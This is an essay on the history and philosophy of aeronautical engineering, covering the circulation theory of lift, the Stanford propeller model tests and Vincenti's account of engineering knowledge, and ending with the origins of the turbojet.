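When the Wrights flew in 1903, nobody had a theory that could explain what kept them in the air. Schatzberg (2013) writes in *Why airplanes fly* that existing theories predicted either no lift or far less than real wings produced. The lack of a working theory became embarrassing after 1908, when the Wrights demonstrated their aeroplane in Europe and armies began to pay for aviation research. Experts in Britain and Germany backed different theories for most of the next twenty years. Meanwhile, according to *Flying* magazine, manufacturers built tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about why wings worked.

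### Dead air behind a plate

Mathematicians had long studied an "ideal" fluid, which has no friction (viscosity) and cannot be compressed, and they could calculate how it flows around many shapes. But an ideal fluid normally closes up perfectly behind a body, so the pressures on the body cancel out, leaving no drag or lift.

In 1847 George Stokes suggested that the stream might break away from a plate instead of closing up behind it. Hermann von Helmholtz and others developed the idea, and Lord Rayleigh calculated the force on a flat plate held at an angle to the wind. In this theory of discontinuous flow, the stream separates at the plate's front and rear edges and leaves a wake of dead air behind it. The moving air on one side of the plate pushes harder than the dead air on the other.

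In *Vorticism in Aeronautics*, a series for the British magazine *The Aeroplane*, Sayers (1923) accepted that such wakes form behind badly shaped bodies. But air flows quite differently around a wing at ordinary angles, and the measured lift is much greater than the theory predicts.

### Circulation

Air moves faster over the top of a lifting wing than underneath it, and by Bernoulli's equation the pressure is lower where the air is faster. The rival theory treats this flow as the sum of a uniform stream with speed V and a current that circles the wing, running with the stream above and against it below. The strength of the circling current is the circulation, Γ. One calculates it by taking a closed loop around the wing, multiplying each short length of the loop by the speed of the air along it, and adding up the results.

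Suppose a thin, flat wing measures c from front to back, and the air moves at V + u above it and V − u below. If ρ is the density of the air, the pressure difference is ½ρ(V + u)² − ½ρ(V − u)², which equals 2ρVu. The lift on each unit of span, L′, is therefore 2ρVuc. The circulation is (V + u)c − (V − u)c, or 2uc, so

L′ = ρVΓ

In *Applications of Modern Hydrodynamics to Aeronautics*, Prandtl proves the formula more generally, from the momentum and pressure of the air far from the wing. He credits the formula to Martin Kutta (1902) and Nikolai Joukowski (1906), who found it independently.

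Frederick Lanchester, an English car engineer, had the idea before either of them, though not the formula. *Frederick W. Lanchester and Aerodynamics* (Cummings, 2024) recounts that Lanchester lectured on it in Birmingham in 1894, that the Physical Society rejected a revised paper, and that he published it in a book in 1907. He used little mathematics and invented his own vocabulary, calling circulation "peripteral motion". Ludwig Prandtl, who led the work at Göttingen, told a London audience, including Lanchester, in 1927 that his group had understood Lanchester at once only because they were already working on similar lines. In 1939 Lanchester was still complaining that the British had named his theory after Prandtl, who in his view had merely added "suitable mathematical embroidery".

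Cummings thinks snobbery towards Lanchester, a practical engineer, may have played a part, but finds little evidence of it. Lanchester also sat on the government's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics from 1909 to 1920, so the leading British experts had plenty of chances to hear his views.

### Where the circulation comes from

The formula gives the lift only if the circulation Γ is known, but the theory of an ideal fluid allows flow past a wing with any value of Γ. Lord Kelvin had also proved that the circulation around a loop of ideal fluid stays constant as the loop moves with the fluid. Air at rest has no circulation, so a wing that starts from rest should never acquire any.

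Kutta and Joukowski determined the amount of circulation, Γ, by considering the flow at the wing's sharp rear edge. Without circulation, air from below would flow around this edge to the upper surface, and its speed at the edge would be infinite. Only one value of Γ prevents this and lets the upper and lower streams leave the edge smoothly, as they do on real wings. For a flat plate at an angle α to the wind, that value is πcV sin α.

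Engineers express lift as a coefficient, C_L, which is the lift divided by the product of ½ρV² and the wing's area. The Wrights' C used a different scale. The trailing-edge condition gives the plate a C_L of 2π sin α, or 0.55 at 5°. Rayleigh's formula for discontinuous flow gives about 0.13 at the same angle.

The condition determines the value of Γ but doesn't explain how the circulation starts. Prandtl explained this with an idea he had presented in a ten-minute talk in 1904. Air touching a surface sticks to it, and the speed rises from zero to that of the stream across a thin "boundary layer". Friction matters inside this layer, while outside it the air behaves almost like an ideal fluid. Behind a blunt body the layer slows, reverses and breaks away in vortices, so the ideal-fluid calculation fails. On a slender body the layer mostly stays attached, so the calculation works best for the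 low-drag shapes that aircraft designers want. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) notes that the talk attracted little attention and that the theory took almost two decades to catch on.

When a wing starts to move, air flows around the rear edge. Friction turns this motion into a vortex, which the wing leaves behind, and an equal and opposite circulation remains around the wing. The circulation around a loop enclosing both is still zero, as Kelvin's theorem requires. The wing keeps shedding vortices until the air from above and below it leaves the edge smoothly.

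The theory used friction only to start the circulation. Sayers wrote that viscosity "is assumed to vanish for all other purposes".

In 1914 Prandtl's assistant Albert Betz tested the theory on a hollow sheet-metal wing whose shape Joukowski had devised. He ran the wing from wall to wall of a wind tunnel, so that almost no air could escape around the ends, and measured the pressure across its surface. The measured pressures agreed well with the calculated ones, although the lift was always a little lower than predicted. At an angle of attack of about 10°, the wing stalled and its lift began to fall, while the calculated lift kept rising.

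*Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) credits Prandtl's 1904 talk with the first theoretical explanation of stalling, yet Sayers wrote in 1923 that nobody had explained it satisfactorily. The two statements are compatible because Prandtl could describe how a flow breaks away from a surface but could not calculate the angle at which a particular wing would stall.

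### The cost of a short wing

Betz's wing had no free ends. On an aeroplane, high-pressure air from below the wing spills around the tips towards the low pressure above, and vortices trail behind. The air between the vortices moves downwards, so the wing flies in a slightly descending current, which tilts its lift backwards. The backward part of the lift is called induced drag, and it would exist even without friction.

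Induced drag depends on the aspect ratio A, the square of the span divided by the area. It is lowest when the lift falls away from the middle of the wing to the tips in the shape of a half-ellipse. In that ideal case the tilt, in radians, is C_L/(πA). Multiplying the lift by the tilt gives the drag, so the induced drag coefficient is

C_D = C_L²/(πA)

The table compares two wings that have the same area but different aspect ratios.

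| | A = 5 | A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward tilt at C_L = 1 | 3.6° | 1.8° |
| Induced drag coefficient at C_L = 1 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| Induced drag per 1,000 pounds of lift at C_L = 1 | 64 pounds | 32 pounds |
| Induced drag coefficient at C_L = 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

Doubling the aspect ratio halves the induced drag but leaves the friction drag about the same. The reduction matters most in slow flight, when a wing needs a high C_L. The wing also has 41 per cent more span and so needs a stronger frame, which the formula does not account for.

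The Wrights had learned from their wind tunnel that long, narrow wings were better, and the formula let a designer calculate how much better. Sayers describes a test of it on wings with aspect ratios from 1 to 7. The experimenters used the theory to convert each wing's measurements into those expected at an aspect ratio of 5. Apart from a few points for the shortest wings, the results fell almost on a single curve, which matched the measurements for the wing with that ratio.

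A designer could therefore test one model and calculate the effect of changing its span. The theory also let designers correct for the walls of the wind tunnel, which had made some earlier comparisons of long and short wings misleading, and estimate a biplane's performance from tests on single wings.

The theory was useful even though it overestimated the circulation. An engineer could measure a wing's lift coefficient, C_L, put it into the formula, and get a good value for the induced drag. Hodgkinson had combined theory and measurement in the same way when he took the failure stress of iron tubes from experiments and calculated the rest. This kind of aerodynamics is engineering science because its users chose their approximations to suit wing design.

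### Bloor's explanation

In *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), the sociologist David Bloor asks why British experts resisted the circulation theory for so long. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because Rayleigh had used circulation to explain why a spinning tennis ball swerves. *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's summary of Bloor's project, also notes that the British knew of the German work and found it unhelpful.

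Bloor looks instead at how the two groups were trained and what their institutions valued. Most of the leading British experts were mathematical physicists from Cambridge. The Germans were engineers from technical colleges who were also good mathematicians. The mathematician Felix Klein had brought Prandtl from the technical college at Hannover to the University of Göttingen. Eckert (2017) describes a seminar Klein ran there in which academics took up practical problems.

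Physicists in Cambridge thought they already had the right equations for a viscous fluid, which Stokes had helped to establish, and wanted a theory of lift deduced from them. The circulation theory started with a fluid that doesn't exist, added a circulation that this fluid could not have produced, and set the amount of circulation by looking at how air leaves a real wing. Engineers in Göttingen, who worked in a tradition called technical mechanics, accepted these steps because the results predicted the forces on wings and guided wing design.

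Leonard Bairstow defended the Cambridge position at an air congress in London on 27 June 1923. He said that lift and drag should follow from Stokes's equations "by mathematical argument and without recourse to experiment" (from Bloor's book, reproduced in Johnson 2012, *The Enigma of Aerofoil 3*). But nobody could solve those equations for a wing. Two years later, Richard Southwell told the Royal Aeronautical Society that "we have next to no idea" why an aerofoil lifts.

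But the theory of discontinuous flow also assumed an ideal fluid, so the demand for a basis in viscous flow cannot by itself explain why the British preferred it. The stall may be part of the reason. Flying says that the British wanted a theory for every angle of attack, while Prandtl concentrated on the small angles at which aeroplanes normally fly. At large angles a wing stalls and leaves a broad wake, much like the one in the theory of discontinuous flow.

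The war also caused delay, since German research was hard to obtain in Britain until 1918, and Prandtl published his full theory of finite wings only in 1918 and 1919. But Lanchester's book and the work of Kutta and Joukowski were in print well before 1914.

### How British opinion changed

Sayers wrote that by 1923 even the theory's British critics admitted that it gave surprisingly accurate results, which they could not explain. The theory's main British advocate was Hermann Glauert of the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, who argued for it at the same congress as Bairstow.

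L. W. Bryant and D. H. Williams then measured the air's speed around a wing that spanned a wind tunnel, which let them compare the circulation directly with the lift. Their results were close to the relation L′ = ρVΓ. The Cambridge physicist G. I. Taylor added a note showing that the relation also holds approximately in a viscous fluid, if the loop used to measure Γ crosses the wake at right angles. This gave the formula some of the support that Cambridge had found lacking. *Referee's report by Geoffrey Ingram Taylor, on a paper* (1925) recommended printing the experiments in full, and *Referee's report by Sydney Chapman, on an appendix to a paper* (1925) did the same for Taylor's note. The Royal Society published both in January 1926.

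Glauert's textbook on the theory appeared that year, and the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dates British acceptance of the theory to about the same time. In 1930 Southwell said that the core of aerodynamic theory had already been available to read in 1914.

Glauert does not fit a simple contrast between Cambridge and Göttingen. Vertipedia's *Hermann Glauert* records that he took first-class honours in mathematics at Cambridge and later won its Rayleigh prize. His career at Farnborough, which had aircraft to develop and test, suggests that where someone worked could matter as much as their training.

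### Does it matter that the Germans were right?

Bloor helped found the "strong programme" in the sociology of science, which explains accepted and rejected beliefs by the same kinds of cause. He therefore gives social reasons for the German success as well as the British failure. The philosopher Christopher Norris criticised this approach in *What Strong Sociologists can Learn from Critical Realism* (2014), though he admired the book's historical detail. Critical realists like Norris object that an account of why a theory won should include that it was closer to the truth.

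In *Reply to Christopher Norris*, Bloor (2014) argues that Norris mistakes symmetry of explanation for "parity of esteem". Sociologists can look for the same kinds of cause behind two beliefs without rating them equally, and can also be realists about the world.

Bloor is right that the behaviour of air cannot explain why Bairstow and Glauert disagreed in 1923, since air behaves the same way in both countries and both men could read the German results. But the behaviour of air does help explain why the British moved towards Göttingen's view rather than Göttingen towards theirs. If Bryant and Williams had found that lift bore no relation to circulation, Glauert's case would have been much harder to make.

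### A theory with known gaps

The Cambridge group judged a theory by whether it followed from the true equations of the fluid, while the Göttingen group judged it by whether it predicted the forces on a wing well enough to design one. By 1926 the circulation theory clearly met Göttingen's standard, but it still falls short of Cambridge's. A century after Prandtl's talk, *Boundary layers and the vanishing viscosity limit for incompressible 2D flow* (2007) describes boundary-layer theory as lacking a "rational framework".

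The case also only partly supports the applied-science view. Prandtl built his theory from Helmholtz's and Kelvin's theorems about vortices, which came from pure science. But aeroplanes flew before anyone had used those theorems to design a wing, and many of the physicists who knew the theorems best objected to how engineers used them. The engineers knew that their theory left out friction and the stall, so they used it to calculate induced drag and kept measuring the other two in wind tunnels.

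## Propeller tests and the kinds of knowledge engineers have

A propeller blade is a rotating wing, but propeller designers got less help from theory than wing designers did. They had two theories. In 1865 Rankine treated the propeller as a disc that pushes fluid backwards. His theory gives an upper limit on efficiency but leaves out the shape of the blades. In 1878 William Froude divided the blade into short strips and calculated the force on each one, as the Wrights later did. Blake Corson, an engineer at the Langley Aeronautical Laboratory in Virginia, thought these theories matched experience remarkably well, given their simple assumptions.

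A designer choosing between two similar blades, though, needed answers accurate to a few per cent. To be that accurate with the strip method, the designer had to correct wing measurements for the angle of the air, the blade's proportions and speed, and interference. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* calls the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory". Engineers therefore measured propellers directly.

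### Forty-eight models

William Durand, a former naval engineer who ran mechanical engineering at Stanford University, and his colleague Everett Lesley tested propellers there from 1916 to 1926. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), they had a $4,000 contract from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the forerunner of NASA, and tested 125 propellers in all.

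Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first 48 propellers, which were wooden models three feet across. A propeller's pitch is the distance it would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood, and its pitch ratio is the pitch divided by the diameter.

| Feature | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Pitch ratio | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | Uniform, variable |
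| Average blade width, as a fraction of the radius | 0.15, 0.20 |
| Blade outline | Nearly straight, tapering |
| Driving face | Flat, curved |

The models covered every combination of these values (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48), so Durand could compare 24 pairs of models that differed only in blade width, 24 that differed only in outline, and so on.

A fan drew air through a wind tunnel at a steady speed while a motor turned the model propeller at various rates. The propeller pulled its shaft forward against a weighing beam, which measured the thrust. To measure the turning force, Durand and Lesley put a coiled spring in the drive shaft and used a telephone receiver to find how far it twisted. Each side of the spring had an electrical contact, and the receiver clicked only when both closed at the same instant. Under load the spring twisted and the clicks stopped. The observer then moved the brush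 for one contact around the shaft until the clicks returned, and the angle it had moved gave the twist.

Narrow blades were generally more efficient than wide ones, tapering blades than straight ones, and flat faces than curved ones. Uniform pitch had a slight advantage over variable pitch. Durand reported exceptions to most of these rules. Blades with curved faces, though generally less efficient, absorbed 11 to 35 per cent more power, so designers could use a smaller propeller to take the full output of an engine. In a second round, reported in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, Durand and Lesley tested 16 more shapes, as well as right-handed and left-handed propellers paired one behind the other.

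### From three feet to eight

These results were useful only if they applied to full-sized propellers. Suppose that, for a given shape, the thrust T depends only on the density of the air ρ, the number of turns per second n, the diameter D and the forward speed V. The product ρn²D⁴ has the units of force, and V/(nD) has no units. T must then equal ρn²D⁴ multiplied by a number that depends only on V/(nD). The same reasoning applies to the power P needed to turn the propeller, with ρn³D⁵ in place of ρn²D⁴. Engineers define

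J = V/(nD), C_T = T/(ρn²D⁴), C_P = P/(ρn³D⁵)

J is the advance ratio, the distance the propeller moves forward in one turn, measured in diameters. Two propellers with the same shape and the same J have the same C_T and C_P, whatever their size. The efficiency η is the useful power, TV, divided by P, so

η = J·C_T/C_P

Durand's example is an eight-foot propeller with the same shape as his first model, turning 20 times a second and moving forward at 72 miles per hour (105.6 feet per second). J is 105.6/(20 × 8), or 0.66. At that value his measurements, converted from the slightly different coefficients he used in 1917, give a C_T of 0.096 and a C_P of 0.0854. The efficiency is 0.66 × 0.096/0.0854, or 74 per cent. At an altitude of 3,000 feet the propeller produces 347 pounds of thrust and needs about 90 horsepower.

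A designer could use J to choose the pitch. Durand found that a higher pitch ratio was more efficient over the usual working range, but a lower one was better when J was very small. At 72 miles per hour, J is 0.66, which favours a pitch ratio of 0.9. At 15 miles per hour, early in the take-off run, J is 0.14 and a lower pitch is better. The designer of an aeroplane for short airfields might therefore choose a lower pitch and give up some efficiency in flight. A higher pitch also absorbs more power at the same J, so the designer must check that the engine can still turn the propeller fast enough. Painter notes that the Stanford data became more influential after the 1930s, when it became possible to change a propeller's pitch in flight.

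Durand knew that thrust depends on more than four quantities, and his fuller analysis included the viscosity of the air, the speed of sound, and the stiffness and density of the blades. He showed that a model can match a full-sized propeller in every respect only if the two are identical. He ignored viscosity because the air around a propeller is so turbulent, and he ignored compression of the air and bending of the blades because experiments suggested that their effects were small. He wrote that only experience, not abstract reasoning, could justify these omissions. As a partial check, he tested four propellers of the same shape, between 30 and 48 inches across, and got nearly the same coefficients for all four.

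Flight tests were a better check. In 1924 Lesley tested five full-sized propellers on an aeroplane at Langley, and Durand tested models of them at Stanford. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model* (Durand and Lesley 1926) reports that thrust and power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight, but that the efficiencies were close, because the two differences nearly cancel in the formula for η. A designer who relied on the models would have predicted the efficiency well, but would have found the propeller harder to turn than expected. The flight measurements also had errors. Lesley had to work out thrust partly from the angle of the flight path, and an error of half a degree could change the result by as much as 4 per cent.

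### When parameter variation works, and when it fails

Vincenti, who also taught at Stanford, began studying these tests because he wanted a historical subject that would take little extra work. In *What engineers know and how they know it* (1990), he argues that parameter variation lets engineers proceed with a design when no theory is accurate or convenient enough to supply the numbers. This works because a designer has a narrower question than a scientist. Someone choosing a propeller needs to know how efficiency changes with pitch, within the range that people can build, and can read this from a curve without knowing how the air moves between the blades.

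The curves may help theorists later. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* uses the Stanford data to examine the usual physical explanation of how propellers work. It reports a straight-line relation in normal flight between the speed of the blade tips and the calculated speed of the air behind the propeller.

Parameter variation becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Five features required 48 models, but ten features with three values each would require 59,049. Engineers therefore have to use theory or experience to decide which few features matter. The results also apply only to the family of designs tested. Durand's first set of curves could help a designer find the best propeller of a familiar kind, but not discover a better kind of propeller.

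The method can also mislead when conditions change. In a 40-mile-per-hour wind, the blade tips of a three-foot model with a J of 0.66 move at about 280 feet per second. The tips of Durand's eight-foot propeller move at about 500 feet per second, and sound travels at about 1,100. As tips approach the speed of sound, compression of the air wastes more and more power. Crowley and Mixson (1927), in *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight*, found efficiencies consistently lower than in model tests, and thought higher tip speeds were probably the main reason. Testing more models at low speed would not have revealed this. But Durand had listed the speed of sound among the quantities he neglected, so engineers had some idea where to look.

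### A box around the propeller

Vincenti's example of a theoretical tool is control-volume analysis. An engineer draws an imaginary box around a device and adds up the mass, momentum and energy that cross the box's surface. From these totals, the engineer can calculate the force on the device, or the power it needs, without knowing how the fluid moves inside the box.

To find a propeller's thrust, imagine a box so large that the air pressure is the same all over its surface. Air approaches at speed V. A mass of air m passes through the propeller each second and leaves the box at a higher speed, U. The rest of the air leaves with the same forward speed it had when it entered, so it contributes nothing. The momentum of the air therefore increases by m(U − V) each second. By Newton's second law this equals the force on the air, and by his third law the air pushes the propeller forward with the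 same force:

T = m(U − V)

The energy of the air gives the power. Each second the propeller adds kinetic energy of ½m(U² − V²), which equals T(U + V)/2. The useful power is TV, so if nothing else wastes energy, the efficiency is

η = 2V/(U + V)

The propeller's power also equals the thrust multiplied by the speed of the air at the disc, so that speed must be (U + V)/2. If the disc has area A, then m is ρA(U + V)/2, and an engineer can calculate U from the thrust. For Durand's eight-foot propeller, U is about 132 feet per second and the ideal efficiency is 89 per cent. The measured efficiency was 74 per cent. The difference of 15 percentage points came from friction, swirling air and other losses that the calculation leaves out.

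The formula shows that a propeller should push a lot of air gently, which favours a large diameter, but it doesn't include the number or shape of the blades. GlobalSpec's *Flight Testing of Fixed-Wing Aircraft* therefore recommends this theory only for estimating the highest possible efficiency, and notes that designers mostly use Froude's strips.

Scientists and engineers had long used arguments of this kind without teaching them as a general method. *Why the Balance Principle Should Replace the Reynolds Transport Theorem*, which summarises Vincenti's history, mentions Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 analysis of a jet hitting a plate and Leonhard Euler's 1754 analysis of a turbine. Prandtl's derivation of lift from the air far from a wing was another such argument. Vincenti traces how the general method developed from 1912 to 1953. By then, engineering textbooks taught it, but physics textbooks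 still left it out. Physicists usually follow a fixed quantity of matter, whereas engineers work with turbines, pumps and propellers that fluid flows through. In a passage quoted in LibreTexts' *Preface*, Vincenti calls the method "an explicit method of bookkeeping".

Control-volume analysis adds no new physics. Sonin (2003), in notes for students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, begins with the laws for a small particle of matter, which any physicist would recognise. If control-volume analysis is a separate kind of knowledge, it differs from physics in how people organise it and what they use it for. The propeller curves also support the stronger claim that engineers know facts that physicists do not.

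### Vincenti's six categories

Vincenti divided the knowledge engineers use in design into six categories. The examples come from his case studies and from cases earlier in this history.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | How a device works, and its usual arrangement | A fixed wing provides lift while a separate engine provides thrust |
| Criteria and specifications | Measurable requirements that a design must meet | How hard a pilot should have to pull on the stick |
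| Theoretical tools | Mathematical methods, theories and concepts | Control-volume analysis |
| Quantitative data | Measured properties, and recommended values | The Stanford propeller curves |
| Practical considerations | What people learn from making and using things | Which sheets are too thin for a countersunk rivet |
| Design instrumentalities | Procedures, ways of thinking and judgement | Deciding whether to trust a promising wind-tunnel result |

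The example of the stick requirement comes from Vincenti's study of work on flying qualities between 1918 and 1943. Pilots could feel that one aeroplane handled better than another, but designers needed a measurable target. Engineers and test pilots gradually found quantities that matched the pilots' opinions, such as the force on the stick for each unit of acceleration in a turn or pull-up. Designers can use aerodynamics to predict this force but not to decide how large it should be, because that depends on pilots' arms and preferences.

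Flush rivets have heads that lie level with an aeroplane's skin and so reduce drag. A worker can cut a conical recess for the head in a thick sheet, but has to press a dimple into a thin one. In the 1930s, aircraft companies learned which method suited which thickness, and how accurately the parts had to fit, largely through trials on the factory floor.

In the late 1930s Consolidated Aircraft had to decide whether to use a wing profile from David Davis, an independent inventor. A wind-tunnel test had shown surprisingly low drag that nobody could explain. The company used the profile on its B-24 bomber. Vincenti thought the low drag probably came from unusually smooth flow over the carefully finished model, which a production wing would not have reproduced. Consolidated had good data but still had to judge how far to rely on it.

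Vincenti also listed seven activities that produce engineering knowledge: transfer from science, invention, theoretical research, experimental research, design practice, production and direct trial. Only one of them takes knowledge from science, so on this account the applied-science view leaves out most of the ways engineers learn. But the list does not show how much each activity contributes, and one theory borrowed from science might matter more than years of direct trial.

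### Variation and selection

Vincenti explained how engineering knowledge grows using a model from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called it "blind variation and selective retention". People seeking completely new knowledge have to try things without being able to foresee the outcome, then keep what works and drop the rest. Vincenti told Invention & Technology that "blind" does not mean random, since engineers rule out many ideas before they test any.

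As engineers learn more, they can reject bad designs at less expense. The Wrights went from testing full-sized gliders to testing small models, and then to choosing propellers by calculation. In Vincenti's account, model tests and theory replace trials of the real machine, so engineers can consider more variations and choose among them faster.

Campbell's model is hard to test because it fits almost any project whose outcome was uncertain, and because, as Vincenti conceded, historians can't observe the mental part of the selection. The Stanford tests were also only partly blind. Durand expected thrust to increase with pitch ratio, and it did, but he needed the experiments to find out by how much. The model fits the Britannia Bridge better, because its engineers didn't expect the thin plates at the top of their tubes to buckle.

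### Is it a separate kind of knowledge?

The philosopher Joseph Pitt agrees with Layton and Vincenti that engineering knowledge is distinct, and in *What Engineers Know* (2001) he argues that it is also more reliable than scientific knowledge. On his pragmatic account, a claim counts as knowledge when the relevant community endorses it by agreed standards, and the final standard is successful action. Scientists explain things with theories, and when a theory fails, its explanations fail too. Engineers have a definite task, so they can tell whether they have succeeded, and they record what worked in reference books that others can use anywhere. Pitt thinks people are wrong to sneer at this as "cookbook engineering", since a recipe that always works is close to the universal and certain knowledge that scientists once hoped for.

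Pitt is right that engineering data can outlast the theories of its time. But he is comparing the most durable part of engineering, its data, with the least durable part of science, its theories. Many scientific measurements also survive a change of theory, and some engineering recipes, such as the old value of Smeaton's coefficient, are wrong. Pitt adds that a recipe works anywhere if the user allows for the circumstances, but allowing for them is often the hard part, as the Wrights found with Lilienthal's table. Durand's curves needed correction at high tip speeds, and it takes some physics to know that tip speed matters.

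Vincenti returned to the subject twice. In *Engineering Knowledge, Type of Design, and Level of Hierarchy* (1992), he wrote that he had been having "second thoughts", although he mainly wanted to clarify the structure behind his case studies and had nothing essentially new to add. That structure depends partly on the type of design. In normal design, engineers improve a device whose working principle and layout they already know. They can divide an aeroplane into wings, fuselage and landing gear, then divide the wing into smaller problems, moving back and forth between levels as the parts affect one another. In radical design, they have no such familiar starting point. Vincenti's categories come mostly from normal design, so they may be a poorer guide to how engineers invent something new.

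Vincenti's later account also blurs the boundary with science. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes wind-tunnel research that he directed between 1946 and 1948. A new theory of supersonic flight predicted that a triangular wing would have less drag if its thickest part were further forward. His team tested one wing with the thickest part 20 per cent of the way back and another with it halfway back. The wing with its thickest part further forward had more drag, contrary to the prediction.

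The theory ignored friction, which is much lower where the air next to the wing flows smoothly than where it is turbulent. To see where the flow was smooth, the team coated the wings with a mixture of mainly glycerin, ran the tunnel, and dusted them with talcum powder. The coating dried faster under turbulent air, so the powder stuck only where the flow had been smooth. The flow was smooth over about a quarter of the first wing and three-quarters of the second. Moving the thickest part forward had reduced the drag from pressure, as the theory predicted, but had increased the drag from friction by more.

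Vincenti remarked that someone who didn't know the purpose of this work could take it for science. He called it engineering science because his team wanted to know whether designers could rely on the theory. He was therefore distinguishing the two by their aims more than their methods, which is close to Layton's position. But the aim did affect the research. A physicist might have been satisfied that the theory was correct for air without friction, but a designer needs the total drag.

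More recently, *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025) argues that the six categories leave out methods, meaning explicit procedures that engineers can teach each other. One example is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through the ways a design could fail, how likely and severe each failure would be, and how they would detect it. A procedure for using a theory is different from the theory, from data, and from a rule of thumb about what a good design looks like. The paper notes that Vincenti took his examples from the middle of the twentieth century, before computers and formal procedures became so important in design.

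Vincenti's design instrumentalities do include "structured procedures", but Stacey and colleagues argue that the procedures he mentions there are very general ways of solving problems, and that he admitted adding the category partly for balance. Their criticism seems right. The Stanford curves fit easily under quantitative data, but parameter variation, the method that produced them, has no obvious place among the six categories, even though engineers can use it on devices unrelated to propellers.

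## The turbojet and failure predicted by theory

Durand's model tests helped designers choose propellers for the aeroplanes of their day. From the late 1920s a few engineers worked on engines for aeroplanes much faster than any yet built, and in 1939 an aeroplane flew with a turbojet instead of a piston engine and propeller. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes the incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The gas then leaves through a nozzle as a fast jet, which pushes the aeroplane forwards.

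Propellers were working well when this research began, and the historian Edward Constant asked why anyone would try to replace them. In a 1973 paper in *Technology and Culture* and in his book *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), he argued that some engineers had scientific reasons to expect propellers to fail.

### A failure that hasn't happened yet

Constant called this a presumptive anomaly, which exists when scientific knowledge implies that a working technology will fail under some future conditions, or that a radically different technology will do much better. It differs from a failure that engineers have already seen, such as the unsteadiness of the suspension bridge that Stephenson replaced near Stockton.

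Constant adapted the word "anomaly" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used it for an observation that doesn't fit scientists' current theory and may lead them to doubt it. Constant's engineers trust the theory and use it to predict that a machine will fail under future conditions. They can therefore start work before anyone has observed the failure, but their prediction may be wrong if the theory or their guess about those conditions is wrong.

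### The tip of the blade

For a propeller of diameter D that turns n times a second at flight speed V, the speed of the blade tips through the air is

√((πnD)² + V²)

The tip of a propeller three metres across that turns 25 times a second has a rotational speed, πnD, of 236 metres per second. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second at sea level and 295 in the cold air above 11 kilometres. The Mach number is the tip's speed divided by the speed of sound.

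| Flight speed (m/s) | Flight speed (mph) | Tip speed (m/s) | Mach number at sea level | Mach number above 11 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 224 | 256 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 180 | 403 | 297 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 559 | 344 | 1.01 | 1.16 |

As a propeller blade approaches Mach 1, shock waves form on it, its drag rises sharply and it loses lift. According to *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry* (Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley, 1978), propellers lose thrust at flight speeds of Mach 0.65 to 0.75, or about 430 to 495 miles per hour at high altitude.

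A designer could gear the propeller to turn more slowly. At 180 metres per second, cutting the rate from 25 turns a second to about 18.6 would bring the tips down to Mach 0.85 at altitude. But for a given power coefficient, the power a propeller absorbs varies with the cube of its turning rate, so the slower propeller would need more or wider blades to absorb the same engine power. At 250 metres per second, gearing can't bring the tips down to Mach 0.85, because they would be moving that fast even if the propeller weren't turning.

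### Thin air and efficient turbines

The propeller's limit mattered only if the rest of the aeroplane could fly that fast. By the 1930s designers had streamlined airframes enough to make such speeds plausible, especially at high altitude. Lift and drag both vary with air density and the square of speed. At 12 kilometres the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so an aeroplane has to fly twice as fast to stay up, but its drag is the same, and the same thrust carries it twice as far in an hour. A piston engine can't easily exploit this, because flying twice as fast at the same thrust takes twice the power, while each cylinder takes in a quarter of the air. Superchargers, which compress the air before it enters the cylinders, only partly make up the difference.

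A gas turbine might do better, but early ones wasted so much energy that they could barely keep themselves running. Suppose a perfect turbine would deliver 100 units of power and a perfect compressor would need 50. If both machines have efficiency e, the turbine delivers 100e and the compressor needs 50/e. Cold air takes less work to compress, so at −56 °C a perfect compressor would need about 38 units instead of 50.

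| Efficiency of each machine | Power left over at 15 °C | Power left over at −56 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −1 | 16 |
| 80% | 18 | 33 |
| 90% | 34 | 48 |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why modest improvements in efficiency mattered so much. In 1926 Alan Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment argued that such improvements were possible. Designers had treated the spaces between turbine blades as passages for gas. Griffith thought the blades were in effect stalled wings, and that giving each one the shape of a good aerofoil would make the losses much smaller. His theory supplied the second half of Constant's argument, that a different technology could do much better.

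### Who relied on which theory

Griffith wanted his turbine to drive a propeller rather than replace it. When Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, brought the Air Ministry a design for a jet engine, Griffith opposed it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006), the ministry, under Griffith's guidance, held that no available material could stand the heat and stress, and that the engine would burn too much fuel.

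As a cadet, Whittle had written a paper arguing that aeroplanes could reach 500 miles per hour only in the stratosphere, and would need a rocket or a gas turbine to do it. *The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) describes how Whittle then considered rockets, a rotating nozzle, a turbine driving a propeller, and a ducted fan driven by a piston engine. In 1929 he thought of replacing the piston engine that drove the fan with a turbine, and he patented the result in 1930.

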